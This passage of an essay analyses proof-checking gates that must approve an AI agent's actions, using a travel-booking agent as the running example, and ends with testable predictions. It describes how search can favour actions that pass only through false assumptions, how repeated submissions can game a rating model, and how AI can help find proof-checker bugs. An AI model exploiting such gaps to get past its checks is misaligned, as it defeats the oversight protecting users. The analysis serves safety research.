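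An overapproximation is sound only if it includes the mechanisms nobody has discovered yet. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, objects that biologists don't know what about 40% of human RNA does and that such proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Cell entry is a narrower question, but the objection still partly applies.

Omohundro suggested a simpler rule in a comment on Ammann's post. A DNA synthesiser would make only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. The proof would then have to show only that a sequence is on the list, which is as formal a property as anything in CompCert. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and it can make mistakes.

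Hatfield-Dodds replied below the same post that the whole programme was "vaporware", complaining that its advocates retreat to well-understood domains when asked whether it is feasible and return to the dangers of general AI when asked whether it matters. The complaint has some merit, since Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for things like power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds also wrote that monitoring a system at run time would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", but the guarantee is conditional, and a run-time monitor can test one of the conditions.

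Dickson's last objection is that nobody can tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ciliberto and colleagues use remote attestation, in which hardware certifies which software is running, so both parties can check the Airlock before they sign. This answers the objection for software, but the parties still have to trust the hardware, and Rutkowska's group had broken one of Intel's boot mechanisms by 2010.

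Murray and van Oorschot wrote about verified software in general, but their doubts also apply to agents. They treat "this system is secure" as an inductive claim, which needs observations of the world as well as a proof. They also ask how much a proof is worth once one of its assumptions has failed, and they know of no way to measure it. For the travel agent, the proof might still be worth quite a lot, because a hidden tourist tax invalidates the guarantee for the budget clause but not the one for the passport clause.

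People may change a system to suit the proof. Two researchers who wanted to prove the WireGuard network protocol secure added an extra message to it, so their proof covered a version that nobody had implemented. Someone writing an agent's contract could similarly limit the price of a hotel because "worth the money" is too hard to formalise.

Both sides use bridges as an example. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. Murray and van Oorschot point out that nobody calls a bridge "proved". Both points are right, and together they suggest judging gated agents, whose actions must be proved safe, by their failure rates.

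### How the positions moved in 2025 and 2026

Dalrymple's programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency had dropped its plan to train specialised AI models, because general ones had improved so fast, and would focus instead on tools for modelling and proof.

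Ammann, who was directing the programme by May 2026, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and made cybersecurity the first application. *Safeguarded AI* cites the HACMS helicopter trial as evidence that verified components can withstand attack. It also acknowledges that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

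This is closer to Dickson's position than the 2023 and 2024 papers were, because Dickson had always expected verification to be useful for code. The disagreement is now about agents that act in the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, from October 2026, is a bet that proofs can already work for such agents when they handle payments, bookings and documents.

### What the proof is about

CompCert's checker for register allocation can examine everything it has to compare, but an agent's checker has only a record of the world, and someone has to make sure that record is right.

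The size of this difference depends on the task. A bank balance is whatever the bank's ledger records, and a person has access to a file if the computer's access list grants it. If an agent only changes such records, its checker can examine nearly everything that matters, as a compiler's can. But whether a hotel room is quiet or an infant is healthy is a fact outside the records. Most useful tasks involve both kinds of fact, and people often care about a record only because of something outside it. For example, a payment can be within budget and correctly recorded but still go to a swindler.

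### When the world changes

A theorem about a compiler stays useful as long as the language and the processor stay the same, and both change slowly and with published notice. Facts about the world change faster. If a hotel confirms a family's booking at three o'clock and later cancels it, it is still true that the hotel confirmed the booking at three o'clock, but it is no longer true that the family has a room.

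Ciliberto and colleagues deal with short delays by letting the Airlock take a limited number of steps of its own between the agent's last look at the records and its next action. The proof has to cover every change the model allows during those steps.

This doesn't help with changes that the model leaves out. If the booking service introduces a new fee next month, the formal description of the tool becomes false even though nobody has changed the contract. The agents themselves can cause such changes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Hotels may likewise start uploading more flattering photos once they learn that an AI model rates them.

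One defence is to predict less far ahead. Ammann describes a design in which a simple backup controller can take over from the main one. The proof then has to show only that the backup could still rescue the system after the next two steps, so nobody has to predict the whole task. This works if there is a reliable backup, as there may be in a power station, but an agent that has just sent a confidential document to the wrong person has none.

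### Choosing among actions that pass

An agent finds its actions by search, and the search can favour actions for which an assumption of the safety proof fails. The programs that people compile with CompCert, by contrast, were not written to exploit its false assumptions.

Suppose that one candidate action in a million passes the checker only because an assumption is false. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one such action appears among N candidates is

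1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

If one in a million candidates is such an action, the chance that at least one appears is about 0.1% among 1,000 candidates and 63% among a million. The rate of one in a million is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the actual rate. The chance is also 63% if an agent considers 1,000 candidates for each of 1,000 decisions.

An unsafe candidate can do harm only if the agent chooses it. Suppose a tenth of all candidates pass the checker, so that one accepted candidate in 100,000 is unsafe. The risk then depends on how the agent chooses among the accepted candidates.

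| Choice among accepted actions | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Highest score, when unsafe actions score highest | 0.1% | 63% |
| Highest score, when unsafe actions score lowest | Almost never | Almost never |

An agent that picks the highest-scoring action will tend to pick unsafe ones when the false assumption hides something that would have lowered their score. If the travel agent searches for the lowest price, hotels that collect hidden charges at the desk will look cheapest, and the agent will tend to choose them without bad intention. The effect is stronger if the agent learns from earlier results which kinds of action score well.

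When a false assumption in the formal model has nothing to do with the agent's score, selecting for high scores does not favour actions that were wrongly proved safe. If the flaw would spoil the agent's own plan, selection works in the user's favour. For example, the model for booking a family's trip might ignore that some hotels sell the same room twice. An agent that wants the trip to succeed would avoid those hotels if it could recognise them.

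The travel contract's hotel ratings show how hard it is to prevent this kind of search. The Airlock records each rating, so the agent can't resubmit the same hotel until it gets a 7. But it can submit other hotels. If the rating model wrongly approves one bad hotel in 1,000, an agent that submits 1,000 bad hotels has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. An agency that earns commission from bad hotels would have a reason to try. The contract could limit the number of requests, but only if the people who wrote it had thought of this.

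Real candidates usually come from the same AI model, so they aren't independent. The average of one in a million could mean that one task in 1,000 has a flaw, and that one candidate in 1,000 exploits it on those tasks. For a task picked at random, the chance of meeting an unsafe candidate would then be at most 0.1%, even with a million candidates. On a task with a flaw, however, a large search would almost certainly turn up an unsafe candidate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) includes such correlations in its model of how to divide computing power between generating answers and checking them.

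The nearest experimental evidence comes from programming. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. Let c be the share of attempts that are correct and f the share that are wrong but pass. If every correct program passes, the accepted program is correct with probability c/(c + f), however many attempts the model makes. With c at 20% and f at 5%, that probability is 80%. When the paper's scoring penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

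Unit tests let through far more errors than a proof checker does, so these figures don't apply directly to gated agents. The model in the experiment also stops at the first program that passes instead of searching for the one with the highest score. This matches the first row of the table, so the experiment doesn't test the 63% case.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed their tests. This suggests that a more capable agent should exploit fewer false assumptions by accident, but it is also better at finding them if its score depends on it. Monniaux and Boulmé's reassurance about bugs in Coq applies only to bugs exploited by accident, and the Lean bugs of 2026 showed that AI models can help people find faults in a proof checker.

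Ammann proposes to limit the agent's freedom by requiring a proof that its solution is the only one that meets the specification. The agent then has one bit of choice, because it can only give that answer or refuse. A looser limit of ten bits would leave it 1,024 options. Requiring a unique solution suits problems with a single right answer, but a family could accept many hotels, so someone would have to add a rule such as "take the cheapest". That rule would select the hotel with the hidden charges just as reliably as a dishonest agent would. Choosing at random among actions that are good enough would avoid this, but the hotels would be somewhat worse.

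### Predictions

The predictions below assume that the record of verified software carries over to agents whose actions must be proved safe. The thresholds are rough judgements, because nobody has yet collected failure data for such agents.

1. Investigators will trace most harm to specifications, tool models and the unverified code around the gate. Among the first 50 incidents with a published cause, fewer than five will involve a proof checker that accepted an invalid proof. Five or more would refute this.

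2. Faults in the checker will become more common when someone has a reason to look for them. If the operator of a gate built on a full proof assistant offers a large public reward for a false proof that the gate accepts, somebody will win it within two years. The prediction fails if the reward is still unclaimed by then. A checker of only 300 lines might well hold out longer.

3. Agents that only change ledgers, code or access rights will cause at least ten times fewer failures per accepted action than agents whose safety depends on physical things or on people's behaviour. A smaller gap would refute this, provided that the comparison counts failures in the same way for both.

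4. Gates will get worse with age unless someone maintains their models. Across at least ten deployments that go a year without maintenance, the failure rate will be higher in the last three months than in the first three, mostly because outside services have changed. Equal or falling rates would refute this.

5. As the software around the gates improves, errors in specifications will make up a growing share of what remains. They were two of the 16 bugs in Fonseca's audit, or one in eight. A share of one in eight or less among the first 50 incidents would refute this.

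6. More search will produce more unsafe actions when the score rewards them. Researchers could test this now by leaving a hotel charge out of a tool's formal model and having the same agent choose the cheapest accepted booking from 10, 1,000 and 100,000 candidates. The share of bookings that exceed the real budget should rise with the number of candidates, and should stay level if the agent chooses at random among the accepted ones. If it stays level even when the agent chooses by price, selection is a smaller danger than the calculation suggests.
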